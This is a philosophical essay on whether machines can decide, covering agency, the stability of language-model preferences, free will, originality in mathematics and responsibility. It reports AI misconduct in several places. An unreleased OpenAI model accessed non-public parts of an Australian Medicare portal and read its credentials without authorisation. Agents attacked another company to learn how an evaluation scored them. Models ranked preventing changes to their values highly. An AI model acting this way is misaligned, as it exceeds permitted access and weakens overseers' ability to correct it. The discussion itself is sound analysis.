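A chess engine compares the legal moves and picks the one that scores best on a function its programmers gave it. This looks like choosing among options in the light of a goal. List still concludes that the engine does not choose, because one could also describe it as a fixed rule that takes each position to the next, without mentioning goals. This verdict is less secure. Nobody could write out the rule position by position, so anyone who states it has to refer to the scoring function, and List concedes in a footnote that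 this may bring the choice back in. People certainly play better against such an engine when they consider what goal its moves serve. On the relaxed test, it seems to be a borderline case with a very narrow range of goals.

Suppose the bank's language-model agent finds that an applicant's salary payments stopped in March, searches her credit file, asks her for a recent payslip and puts the application on hold. An engineer could explain this by listing the billions of multiplications in the network. The list would be accurate, but it would not show what the agent would have done with a different bank statement. If the bank knows instead that the agent was trying to verify her income, and that the statement cast doubt on it, the bank can infer that the agent would probably not have asked for the payslip had the payments continued. An August 2026 report by METR, a research group that tests AI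 systems, similarly explained an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company mainly by the agents' apparent aim of finding out how an evaluation scored them.

The loan officer passes more easily than the agent, because what she wants and believes explains far more of her life, including how she votes, why she turns up for work and why she keeps some promises and breaks others. What the agent "wants" explains its conduct on one application and perhaps little else. List allows that the capacity comes in degrees and does not claim that any current system has it, though he mentions that Martela claims this for agents built on language models.

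### Where philosophers draw the line

*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) takes the essential property of an agent to be the ability to model the consequences of its possible actions. A thermostat lacks this ability, but a chess engine that looks several moves ahead seems to have it. The engine would therefore count as an agent on this account, even though it fails List's test.

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that only reinforcement learning produces agents. In reinforcement learning, the system tries outputs and receives a reward, which may depend on what its outputs lead to later. Butlin's reason is that only this kind of training responds to the value of an output as a means to something else. The bank's scoring model came from supervised learning, which fits a system's outputs to known answers, so it is not an agent by this criterion. A language model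 that has only learned to continue existing text would not seem to be one either, but the same model has a better claim once developers have rewarded it for completing tasks.

The question may not have a single yes-or-no answer. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung proposes five dimensions on which systems can differ. He holds that chatbots without added tools lack autonomy and efficacy, as he defines them. The last column of the table applies his definitions to the bank's agent.

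| Dimension | What it measures | Chatbot without tools | The bank's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Aiming at certain states across many situations | Minimal: accurate text prediction | Completing the application |
| Autonomy | Functioning without someone else's intervention | None: it waits for each prompt | Some: one instruction sets off many steps |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without someone else's help | None: a person must act on the text | Some: other software carries out its commands |
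| Planning | Making choices that depend on one another over time | Little, if it keeps nothing between conversations | Some, within the task |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs and reflecting on one's reasons | Open | Open |

Tools and longer tasks have therefore moved language models along at least two of the dimensions, without anyone settling whether the models have beliefs.

Dung also distinguishes goal-directed control from habit. An agent acting from habit has learned which actions tend to be rewarded, whereas a goal-directed agent judges an action by what it expects the action to achieve. Psychologists test for this in rats by making a food less attractive and watching whether they still press the lever that delivers it. The bank could try something similar by telling its agent that payslips no longer prove anything, because a forger has been selling them, and watching whether the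 agent still asks for them.

Some philosophers think the question of whether machines can have beliefs is fairly easy to answer. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that, on a wide range of theories, "language agents", which store what they learn and plan as sentences, can have beliefs and desires. On one theory, believing something means having a sentence in an inner language that plays the right part in producing behaviour, and a language agent's sentences are in plain English. The argument does not work on every theory. Those who tie beliefs to the particular way human minds work may deny that something with such a different internal structure can have them.

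List, following Levinstein and Herrmann, argues that training a language model to predict text could produce states that work as beliefs, because the model may need an accurate map of the world to predict text well. This is his reply to the familiar objection that a language model merely produces text that fits the statistics of its training data. He cites a study by Gurnee and Tegmark in which models had developed internal representations of where places are and when events happened, and these held up when the researchers varied the wording. Such representations are not desires, however, and the evidence about desires is more mixed.

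### Do language models have stable preferences?

Explaining what an agent does by what it wants is useful only if its wants stay the same for a while. If the bank's agent ranked outcomes differently each time someone rephrased the question, its ranking would explain very little, and it would not meet the second half of the test for causal control.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, put this to the test with 23 language models and 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. Each question offered two outcomes and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The researchers asked it in both orders and pooled the answers. They then gave each outcome x an average value μ(x) and a spread σ(x), chosen so that this formula fitted the answers as closely as possible:

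P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If x is worth one unit more than y and both have a spread of 0.5, the number in the brackets is about 1.41 and the model should prefer x about 92% of the time. A good fit means the choices look as if they came from a single scale of value.

The fit improved as models got larger. For the largest models, the chance that three outcomes formed a cycle, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1%, compared with 25% for random answers. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest estimated value more than 60% of the time. The researchers could also estimate the values from the models' internal activity, which suggests that the scale is more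 than a pattern in the answers. However, the design can make models look better at comparing outcomes than they are. A model that answered "A" to every question would be scored as exactly indifferent between all the outcomes, even though it had not compared them.

Mazeika and colleagues had checked that their results held across changes in language, spelling and phrasing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) changed the task instead. They asked five models to choose between pairs drawn from 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The broad order was stable, with an average rank correlation between contexts of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. But 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The rates at which models traded one outcome for another were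 less stable. For the typical pair, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

In a separate experiment by Trhlik and colleagues on which countries models favour, the task mattered much more than the phrasing. In one model, changing the task produced significant differences in 37% of comparisons, while paraphrasing did so in 10%. Wording can still matter a lot when it changes what a question emphasises. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models a voting problem that set each voter's interest against the group's. Across 20 trials per model, 4.3% of answers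 favoured one option under the first wording and 68.8% favoured it under a second, logically equivalent wording. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the values models expressed in short and long answers.

People's choices also shift with wording. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. 72% chose the programme with a certain result when the description gave the number saved, but 22% chose it when the description gave the number who would die. Nobody concluded that the subjects were not agents, so a shift with wording cannot by itself disqualify machines. People, however, usually have many years of other conduct from which an observer can work out what they want.

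The changes of task are also hard to interpret. A journalist who also posts on Reddit will write different things in the two places without changing her mind, and Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate a change in a model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user expects. List attributes agency to the whole system that the computer runs, not to the hardware, and that system could include the instruction and the tools. On that view, the news writer and the video writer might be two agents built on one model, each with fairly steady aims. The bank would then get a slightly different agent whenever it rewrote its policy.

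The evidence supports explaining what language-model agents do by their broad aims more strongly than by fine trade-offs. This is a problem for the bank, because decisions on applications near the cut-off, where a loan officer's judgement matters most, depend on fine trade-offs.

### Could it have done otherwise?

Rehak (2025) denies in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that AI systems have agency, partly because they behave deterministically, with each state of the machine fixing the next. In his view, the randomness in how a language model chooses tokens makes no difference, because its developers built it in. If having alternatives means that the same physical state could lead to different actions, the bank's agent has no alternatives.

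For all anyone knows, the state of the loan officer's brain and surroundings also fixes what she does next. Philosophers respond to this possibility in three main ways. Compatibilists hold that people can be free even if everything they do has a sufficient cause, and List reports a survey in which almost 60% of professional philosophers took this view. Free-will sceptics hold that nobody is free. A sceptic can consistently say that machines never choose, but must say the same of the loan officer, so scepticism gives no reason to reserve decisions for humans. Libertarians (in a sense unrelated to politics) hold that people are free because their choices are not determined. They can use determinism to separate people from machines, but they need evidence that human choices are undetermined. Even that evidence would not be enough, because an engineer could connect the bank's agent to a source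 of quantum randomness, and hardly anyone would think that this made it free.

List is a compatibilist, but he insists on real alternatives. He finds them at the level of description where people talk about what an agent has noticed and wants. At that level, "The agent has noticed that the salary payments stopped and has not yet responded" fits a vast number of exact states of the computer. Some may lead to a request for a payslip and others to a refusal, so both remain possible. A critic may say that this only groups states together and ignores their differences, and that a tossed coin would have alternatives in the same sense. List could accept that the coin has alternatives, because it fails his other two conditions. The criticism is stronger against his claim that such alternatives are real, but it applies equally to people, so anyone who rejects the argument for machines on this ground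 must also reject it for the loan officer.

An action can be predictable and still be a choice. List's friends know that he will order a drink without alcohol, but he still chooses it. He argues similarly that Martin Luther, who said "I can do no other", could have recanted, but only by giving up his values, which he was not prepared to do. Training a model so thoroughly that it refuses a certain request every time does not rule out that refusing is a choice, though it may show that the developers largely shaped that choice.

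### Goals from outside

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (2025), Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore deny that current systems have genuine agency, because they operate within pre-programmed objectives. Rehak similarly regards AI systems as tools whose intentions come from elsewhere and whose outputs, including any randomness or errors, result mainly from design decisions.

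The usual reply is that human goals also come from outside. Nobody chooses her genes, her parents or her first language, and the loan officer's goals at work were set by the same bank that sets the software's. This reply refutes the claim that a goal that comes from outside can never be one's own, because by that standard nobody would have goals of their own.

This argument doesn't address two differences between the loan officer and the software. First, she can come to think that the bank's lending policy is unjust and resign or argue with her manager. Second, her parents shaped her but cannot reset her if they dislike the result, whereas operators, as Rehak points out, adjust a system when it does not serve their purposes. If an employer could rewrite a person's desires overnight, most people would hesitate to call those desires her own. A better version of the outside-goals objection would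 therefore ask whether the agent can revise its goals and whether someone else can overwrite them at will, rather than where they came from.

Both of these come in degrees, and neither seems impossible for a machine. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave lower rankings to futures in which their own strongly held preferences were reversed, though they stress that this does not show that models resist changes to their values. Stating a preference is also different from being able to protect it. As long as developers can retrain a model whenever they like, its hold on its goals is weaker than the loan officer's, even if it can reason about them as well as she can.

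The claim that a machine's output is really its designers' decision is also weak because designers choose the training data, the rewards and the tools, but not each output, and often not the preferences that result. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. It is hard to believe that anyone at OpenAI decided on that rate. Calling it a design decision stretches "decision" to cover effects that nobody intended or foresaw. Rehak also has the practical worry that talk of independent agents distracts from the organisations that build and deploy the systems. That is a good reason to keep asking what those organisations did, but it does not show that the systems are not agents. Employers answer for their employees, who are still agents. List himself holds that moral responsibility requires the capacity for moral thought as well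 as free will in his sense.

Some people object that AI systems act only when someone prompts them. List compares such a system to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the year, and imagines a drone that patrols a coast for months and responds to threats nobody specified in advance. Waiting for a request, as a loan officer waits for applications, does not prevent someone from choosing how to respond.

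### Stakes and consciousness

The machine that stored a random preference for music and stuck to it did not seem to be deciding, because nothing would go badly for it in the wrong career. A living thing, by contrast, can be harmed, and even bacteria, as Dung notes, avoid harmful substances in ways that help keep them intact. When software approves a bad loan, the bank loses money and the borrower may lose her home, but the software runs as before.

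Rewards in training do not give the software a stake. A reward is a number that a procedure uses to adjust the network, and in normal use at the bank there may be no reward at all. But choosing does not always require a personal stake. Courts try to exclude jurors who stand to gain from the verdict, though a juror does need to care about getting it right. If caring means having a fairly stable concern that guides what one does and how one responds to mistakes, then experiments like those on preferences can test whether a machine cares, and the case that present systems do is uneven. If caring requires that something feels good or bad, then the objection depends on consciousness.

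Rehak's definition of agency includes a moment of conscious decision, while List and Dung deliberately leave consciousness out. List thinks a being could in principle meet his three conditions without experiencing anything, and another could have experiences without controlling anything. Dung argues that consciousness is so hard to study that including it in the definition of agency would make agency just as contested. These are good reasons for researchers to treat agency and consciousness separately, but they do not show that choice without experience is possible, and Dung says it remains an open question whether intentional action requires consciousness. Objections to machine choice based on determinism or the outside origin of goals can also be raised against human choice, but an objection based on lack of consciousness cannot, because people are conscious.

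The argument that no machine could choose because it lacks consciousness needs two premises: that choosing requires consciousness, and that no machine could be conscious. List's comparison with corporations gives some reason to doubt the first. Economists explain what firms do by their aims and options, and people readily say that a bank has decided to close a branch, though few think the bank feels anything. A defender can reply that the conscious people on the bank's board made the decision. That is true of most banks today, but it would be harder to say of a bank whose directors had handed its lending policy to software.

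## Can a machine originate anything?

If a bank's directors let software set its lending policy, the software might start accepting fishing licences as security for loans, which no bank had tried before. People who think that deciding takes originality would ask whether the idea was the software's own or came from the people who built the software and wrote the text it learned from. People had such doubts about machines before the electronic computer existed.

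In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never completed. The engine was to take its instructions from punched cards, and her last note works through the cards it would need to calculate the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence used in many branches of mathematics. The same note contains what philosophers now call Lovelace's objection. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

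Her position was more careful than those words suggest when quoted alone. She meant them as a warning against exaggerated hopes for the engine, and in the same paragraph she warned against undervaluing it once those hopes had faded. In the previous note, she imagined people inventing arbitrary laws for a series and using the engine to work out results they would not otherwise have thought of, though she expected little more from this than amusement. So she accepted that the engine could produce results new to everyone, but denied that it could anticipate truths that nobody had given it a method for reaching.

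*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) splits the objection that machines cannot originate anything into several claims and answers them separately. One claim is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing replied that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow from a seed planted by teaching. Another claim is that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had not worked out carefully what they would do. He thought philosophers were prone to assume that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once.

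Turing's reply about surprise is weak. A pocket calculator will surprise anyone who is bad at arithmetic, but only because of that person's limitations. Turing expected critics to say that the creative act belonged to whoever was surprised, and answered that the same would then be true when a book or another person surprises us. That is fair, but it makes surprise useless as a sign of originality in either case. His point about teaching is harder to dismiss, because if owing something to one's education ruled out originality, almost no one would be original.

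Turing returned to Lovelace at the end of the paper, where he proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. The teacher would often have little idea what was happening inside the machine. People would then know how to order the training but not the result, which is roughly the position of a bank whose scoring model has weights that nobody chose. Turing also compared ideas to neutrons entering a pile of uranium. In most minds, an idea sets off less than one further idea on average and the effect dies away, while in a few it sets off a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made to behave like those few, but did not claim to have shown that it could.

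### New to whom?

A child who notices that adding up the odd numbers always gives a square (1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9) has discovered something mathematicians have known since antiquity. The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, in *The Creative Mind* (1990), called an idea like this psychologically creative, because it is new to the person who has it. An idea is historically creative if nobody has had it before. Boden thought psychological novelty mattered more for understanding minds, since whether someone else had the idea first is an accident of history.

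The distinction is hard to apply to a language model because it is unclear what the model already "had". In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, objected that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. As The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains, the model had found published papers that Bloom had missed, which was useful, but the solutions were not new. It is harder to judge cases between copying a proof and inventing one, where a model's training text contained all the pieces but nobody had put them together.

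Boden also distinguished three ways of producing new ideas. The first is to combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as with loans and fishing licences. The second is to explore a style of thinking within its existing rules, as chess players do when they find a new line in a known opening. The third is to change one of those rules, which makes previously impossible ideas possible. Boden's example is the chemist August Kekulé's proposal that benzene was a closed ring. Chemists had thought of carbon molecules as open strings, and his proposal gave them a new range of structures to look for.

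Recombination is one of Boden's kinds of creativity, and much respected human work consists of little else. People who say that machines only recombine their training data usually mean that machines cannot achieve transformation, another of Boden's kinds.

### Does a new thing need a creator?

The philosopher Berys Gaut concluded in "The Philosophy of Creativity" (2010) that creativity belongs to agents, who act with a purpose, understand something of what they are doing and judge whether it is any good. He drew on cases like diamonds, which are new and valuable, though nobody calls the earth creative for forming them from carbon under pressure. Elliot Samuel Paul and Dustin Stokes defend a similar view in "Attributing Creativity" (2018). They argue that calling a poem creative partly describes how it came about, so the same words produced by wind on sand would not be creative.

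Researchers who build creative programs have usually preferred to judge them from the outside. Simon Colton and Geraint Wiggins (2012) define their field, computational creativity, by behaviour that unbiased observers would deem creative. One argument for this approach is that referees who don't know who wrote a paper can still tell whether its theorem is new and worth having. If they later learned that a program had proved the theorem, it would be no less new.

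Both sides have a point, because the referee is assessing a theorem while Gaut, Paul and Stokes are asking whom to credit for it. Copyright and patent law have their own reasons for asking about credit. If deciding requires originality, it has to be the kind that concerns credit, since the new thing must be attributable to whoever decides. This makes originality awkward to use as an argument against machines. If only agents can originate, then "machines cannot originate" follows from "machines are not agents" and adds nothing. Someone who considered the bank's language-model agent a borderline case of agency would also have to consider it a borderline originator. If the product alone is enough, originality becomes a separate requirement that researchers can test, but a machine might meet it.

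Some writers think creativity requires more than agency. In De Gruyter's *Uncopyable?*, Marc Spranger argues that it is more than recombining data and arises from "friction with reality", risk and inner necessity. Much human art may come about this way, but he gives no evidence that work made without risk or necessity is less new. He also concedes that more advanced forms of intelligence may one day surpass people in thought and expression.

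### The Lovelace test

Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci tried to turn Lovelace's objection into a test in "Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test" (2001). A machine passes if it meets three conditions:

- It produces some output, such as a story.
- The output is not a fluke caused by a hardware error, so the machine could do it again.
- The designers, or anyone with their knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the machine produced it.

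The last condition is meant to rule out stories that the designers put into the program themselves. Bringsjord and Ferrucci's story-writing program, BRUTUS, fails this condition because they knew exactly how it produced its stories.

The condition, though, measures how much the designers know. Suppose the bank's scoring model consistently refuses a dentist with an excellent credit record, and nobody at the bank can find out why. On an ordinary understanding of "explain", the model has passed. Yet the refusal is probably a mistake, and there is nothing creative about it. If an engineer later traces the refusal to a mislabelled column in the training data, the model no longer passes, although it has not changed. By the same condition, a composer would stop being original once neuroscientists understood her brain.

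Bringsjord and colleagues could accept a weaker explanation of an output, such as a description of the training procedure and the arithmetic that followed. But designers can always give that description, so no trained model would ever pass, however good its work. The test therefore passes too many machines or none, depending on how strictly one reads "explain".

In 2014 the computer scientist Mark Riedl proposed a replacement called Lovelace 2.0. A human judge asks for a particular kind of thing under particular constraints, such as a story in which a boy falls in love with a girl and aliens abduct him, and checks whether the machine's output meets the request. This test is at least based on the work itself. But it tests whether a machine can work to order, since a person sets the task and decides whether the result is acceptable.

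### Changing the standard

The philosopher Sean Dorrance Kelly made a stronger claim for human beings in a 2019 essay for *MIT Technology Review*, arguing that the highest kind of creative judgement changes the standards by which people judge work. Arnold Schoenberg wrote music without a home key, which was wrong by his teachers' standards. Kelly counts him as an innovator because people came to hear in his music a new view of what music could be. A program might have printed the same notes, but that would not have changed anyone's view of what was worth hearing.

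A program can change its own standards in a trivial sense, since a programmer can let it rewrite the function that scores its output. Random changes of this kind are of no interest. To do what Schoenberg did, a machine would apparently have to produce work that is bad or unclassifiable by existing standards, keep to it for a reason that also guides its later work, and lead others to judge by the new standard because of what the work showed them.

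The closest well-known case comes from the board game Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo, playing the champion Lee Sedol, made a move that it calculated a human would have about a one in 10,000 chance of playing. Commentators suspected a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. Professional players have since changed their minds about which moves are good, partly by studying programs of this kind. So a machine changed the standards experts use to judge moves, but it left in place the more basic standard that a good move helps to win, and winning was the goal its developers had given it.

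Schoenberg may have had no such fixed goal, as defenders of human creativity can say, but he must have had some reason to prefer his new music to the alternatives, even if he could not have stated it in advance. Otherwise he too would have been changing his standards at random. The difference may be that his reason was vaguer than AlphaGo's goal and that he could revise it as he went along. A language model working on something less well defined than Go might do the same. If the bank's agent argued that months in hospital should not count against an applicant, and the bank changed its policy because the argument was good, the agent would have met the last of the three conditions. It would still be unclear whether the agent held to the new standard for a reason or had produced one persuasive paragraph among many.

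### Solving problems that people chose

Mathematics provides the best evidence about machine novelty, because a computer can check a proof and specialists usually know what earlier mathematicians had proved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI models on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose conjectures whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. They worked without human help or internet access, with one attempt per conjecture and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, and the other four models settled none.

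In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra settled three more problems. The oldest dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The powers of two have this property. In the set 1, 2, 4 and 8, the largest number is half of 2⁴. The set 3, 5, 6 and 7 also has the property, but its largest number is only 7. Erdős asked whether the largest number in such a set of n numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that for any fraction, however small, some set has a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

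Nobody had published a proof of this for the model to copy, so the result was new in Boden's historical sense. This does not show that its ideas were new. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even famous problems may be solved by a small variation on known methods, and that experts may need a long time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged one. Bloom found the argument more natural after he recast it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points.

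The attempts cost over $220,000 altogether, and 172 completed attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures produced nothing. The count of five successes was soon out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark publisher's progress page, lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October 2026, with many of the solutions from a single release by OpenAI.

That release, on 6 October, consisted of 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results, mostly the work of a model that OpenAI had not made public. The claims include progress towards the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote in a post that this result would earn a human "an instant Fields Medal" (quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*).

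The results have been checked unevenly. At release, 127 of the 372 problems (about 34%) came with a proof that a computer could check, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the share later reached about 42% of the main results. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. It says its own audit found the problems, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

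The release also includes little information about how often the model fails. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published what it judged significant enough, without listing the failures. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, but this is not a success rate, because the model may have solved other problems that OpenAI thought too minor to publish, and some of the 372 may be wrong.

### Who chose the question, and who saw that the answer was good?

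Bloom picked the 68 conjectures, and he or other people had checked that each formal statement matched what Erdős meant. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and that Erdős was as famous for his questions as for his theorems. Work is divided the same way at Axiom Math, a start-up that says five leading journals have accepted proofs by its software. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), researchers there supply the problem and people write the article that explains the proof.

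Even when people choose the problem, a machine may have to originate steps towards the solution. A mathematician trying to prove a theorem has to guess at smaller statements that would help, and *FrontierMath Erdős* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt as saying that finding these is often much harder than proving them. Astra worked for 27 hours without help in one of its disproofs of Erdős's 1931 conjecture, so it had to find such steps itself.

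The model behind the October release may also have chosen some of the questions it worked on. Infobae reports that several mathematicians told *Scientific American* they doubted whether anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed, and suggested that the model had posed them. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. So far this is only a suspicion, but if it is right, it matters more for originality than any single proof in the collection, and it would be some evidence that a machine can do what Turing hoped for when he compared ideas to neutrons.

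Lean can establish that a proof is valid, which is one part of recognising a good answer. A mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted of ten results that OpenAI published in August. The October manuscripts have met most resistance over whether their results matter. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), written by a mathematician for Information Age, reports that a colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it. Before the release, 28 Fields medallists had signed an open letter warning that AI companies' use of open problems as tests could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding. They were defending the standard that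 a proof should help people understand why something is true. Nothing in the manuscripts suggests that the model was trying to replace that standard.

It is just as hard to settle how much the model owed to others. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly the same distance apart. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the model used existing tools, though apparently no one had used them on this problem before. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics work, said that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". After the August results, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. In Boden's terms, these look like combining and exploring. The missing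 citations are a scholarly failure that human authors also commit, and they make the results look more original than they were.

In September 2026 Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that its model Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen then said, according to *The New York Times*, that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Even if the system was new to science and Claude contributed to describing it, the group may have supplied both the question and much of the answer. Without a record of what the researchers told Claude and when, the novelty of the discovery is weak evidence of what Claude originated.

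### Ideas before and after someone tries them

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto compared ideas for research on language models from 49 human experts with ideas from a model. Seventy-nine experts reviewed the ideas without knowing which were which. On a scale of 1 to 10, they rated the model's ideas 5.64 for novelty on average and the human ideas 4.84. The models are now old, but the experiment had a follow-up that still matters for interpreting such scores.

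In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned ideas from both groups to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper about it. Other experts then reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. The likely explanation is that an idea can look fresh on paper because nobody has yet found out what is wrong with it. The experts who wrote the human ideas may have already rejected similar plans that they knew from experience wouldn't work.

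This shows that a panel's first impression of an idea's novelty is a poor measure of whether the idea is good, but it does not show that current models have the same weakness. In both experiments, people chose the topics and judged the results.

### The same metaphor from 25 models

The 2024 experiment also found that the model repeated itself, which no single idea would reveal. When the researchers had it generate 4,000 ideas on a topic, only about 200 were not near-duplicates of others. Liwei Jiang and colleagues looked for such repetition on a larger scale in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), using 26,000 real requests with no single right answer. In one test, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers described time as a river or a weaver. Models trained by different companies often came up with the same images and sometimes the same phrases.

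Novelty depends on what else is around. A river is a good metaphor for time, but many people would offer it too, and an answer that looks inventive to one user is much less interesting once a thousand others have received it. Repetition matters for decisions as well. A loan officer with an odd view of dentists affects only those who come to her branch, and they can try elsewhere. If every bank ran agents built on similar models, and one agent misjudged an applicant, the others might misjudge her in the same way.

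Part of this sameness comes from how people train and use the models. *Verbalized Sampling* (Jiayi Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces it partly to human raters, who tend to prefer familiar text when they score answers during training. When the researchers asked a model for several answers together with the probability of each, its creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as when they asked for one answer at a time. The models could therefore produce more variety than their usual answers suggested. But a person had to ask for it, and choosing the best answers was a further task.

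### Does deciding need originality?

Even if machines turned out to be unoriginal, they might still be able to make decisions. A magistrate who fines a speeding driver the usual amount makes a decision, as does a manager who approves her hundredth ordinary loan of the year. Neither produces anything new to the world or to themselves. If every decision had to contain something new, most of what courts and banks do would not count as deciding.

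A defender of the requirement might instead use "originate" to mean that an act starts with the agent. A man who gets out of bed originates his getting up in this sense, even if he has done it ten thousand times. Shackle's idea that a decision is a new beginning can be read this way. But originating in this sense is just acting as an agent, so the evidence about proofs and metaphors has no bearing on whether a machine can do it. The claim that machines cannot originate anything is persuasive largely because people confuse the two senses. An unoriginal act can still start with the agent, as the magistrate's fine does. Showing that a model has only rearranged its sources therefore doesn't show that none of its acts could start with it.

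The defender can also weaken the requirement from originality to the capacity for it, as with the clerk who could have objected to the lending policy. On this view, the magistrate decides because she could have seen that this driver was rushing a child to hospital and that the usual fine did not fit. This is the most plausible version of the requirement, and meeting it takes much less than a new theorem. The magistrate only has to notice what the rule leaves out in the case in front of her. Plenty of magistrates have noticed the same thing before, so this is at most novelty of Boden's psychological kind. Researchers could test whether a machine does this as reliably as she does by giving both of them cases with details that the rules do not mention. Success in mathematics is poor evidence either way, because someone has usually stated the mathematical question exactly, while the magistrate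 has to notice that there is a question.

Originality can even be a fault in someone who decides about other people. Drivers who did the same thing in the same circumstances have a claim to the same treatment, and a magistrate who took a new approach to each would soon face appeals. If she makes an exception for a parent on the way to hospital, she has to be ready to make it for the next one too, and the exception then becomes a rule that a clerk or a program could apply.

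## Must whoever decides be able to answer for the decision?

If a magistrate lets off one parent who was taking a child to hospital and fines another, the second parent can ask her why. The magistrate may have a good answer, perhaps that the second child had only a grazed knee. Many people think a machine could never answer for a decision in this way. In *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, Alrawashdeh (2023) argues that computers cannot be moral agents, so nobody would be responsible for a computer's decision that did not trace back to a person. She concludes that computers should not make such decisions. A stronger view holds that being able to answer for a choice is part of deciding, so a machine that cannot answer has not decided, however good its selection. Both views are easier to assess once we separate several things people mean by "responsible".

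### Who answered for the Medicare portal

In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, OpenAI asked an unreleased model to find out what the government spent on medicines for skin diseases in communities in the Australian state of Victoria, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. When the model had trouble getting the figures, it took steps that nobody had authorised. It got into non-public parts of a government statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, ran commands, read internal files and credentials, and saved files of its own. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records.

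The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* dates the access to 18 June. OpenAI learnt of it in August and told the government on 10 September, in an e-mail to a publicly available address. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Sam Altman, the head of the company, had declined to appear. The case involves four kinds of responsibility:

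- Causing: the agent's actions led to the access, and so, more remotely, did those of the people who set the task.
- Answering: members of the inquiry could demand reasons. Asked about the delay, Kwon said that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.
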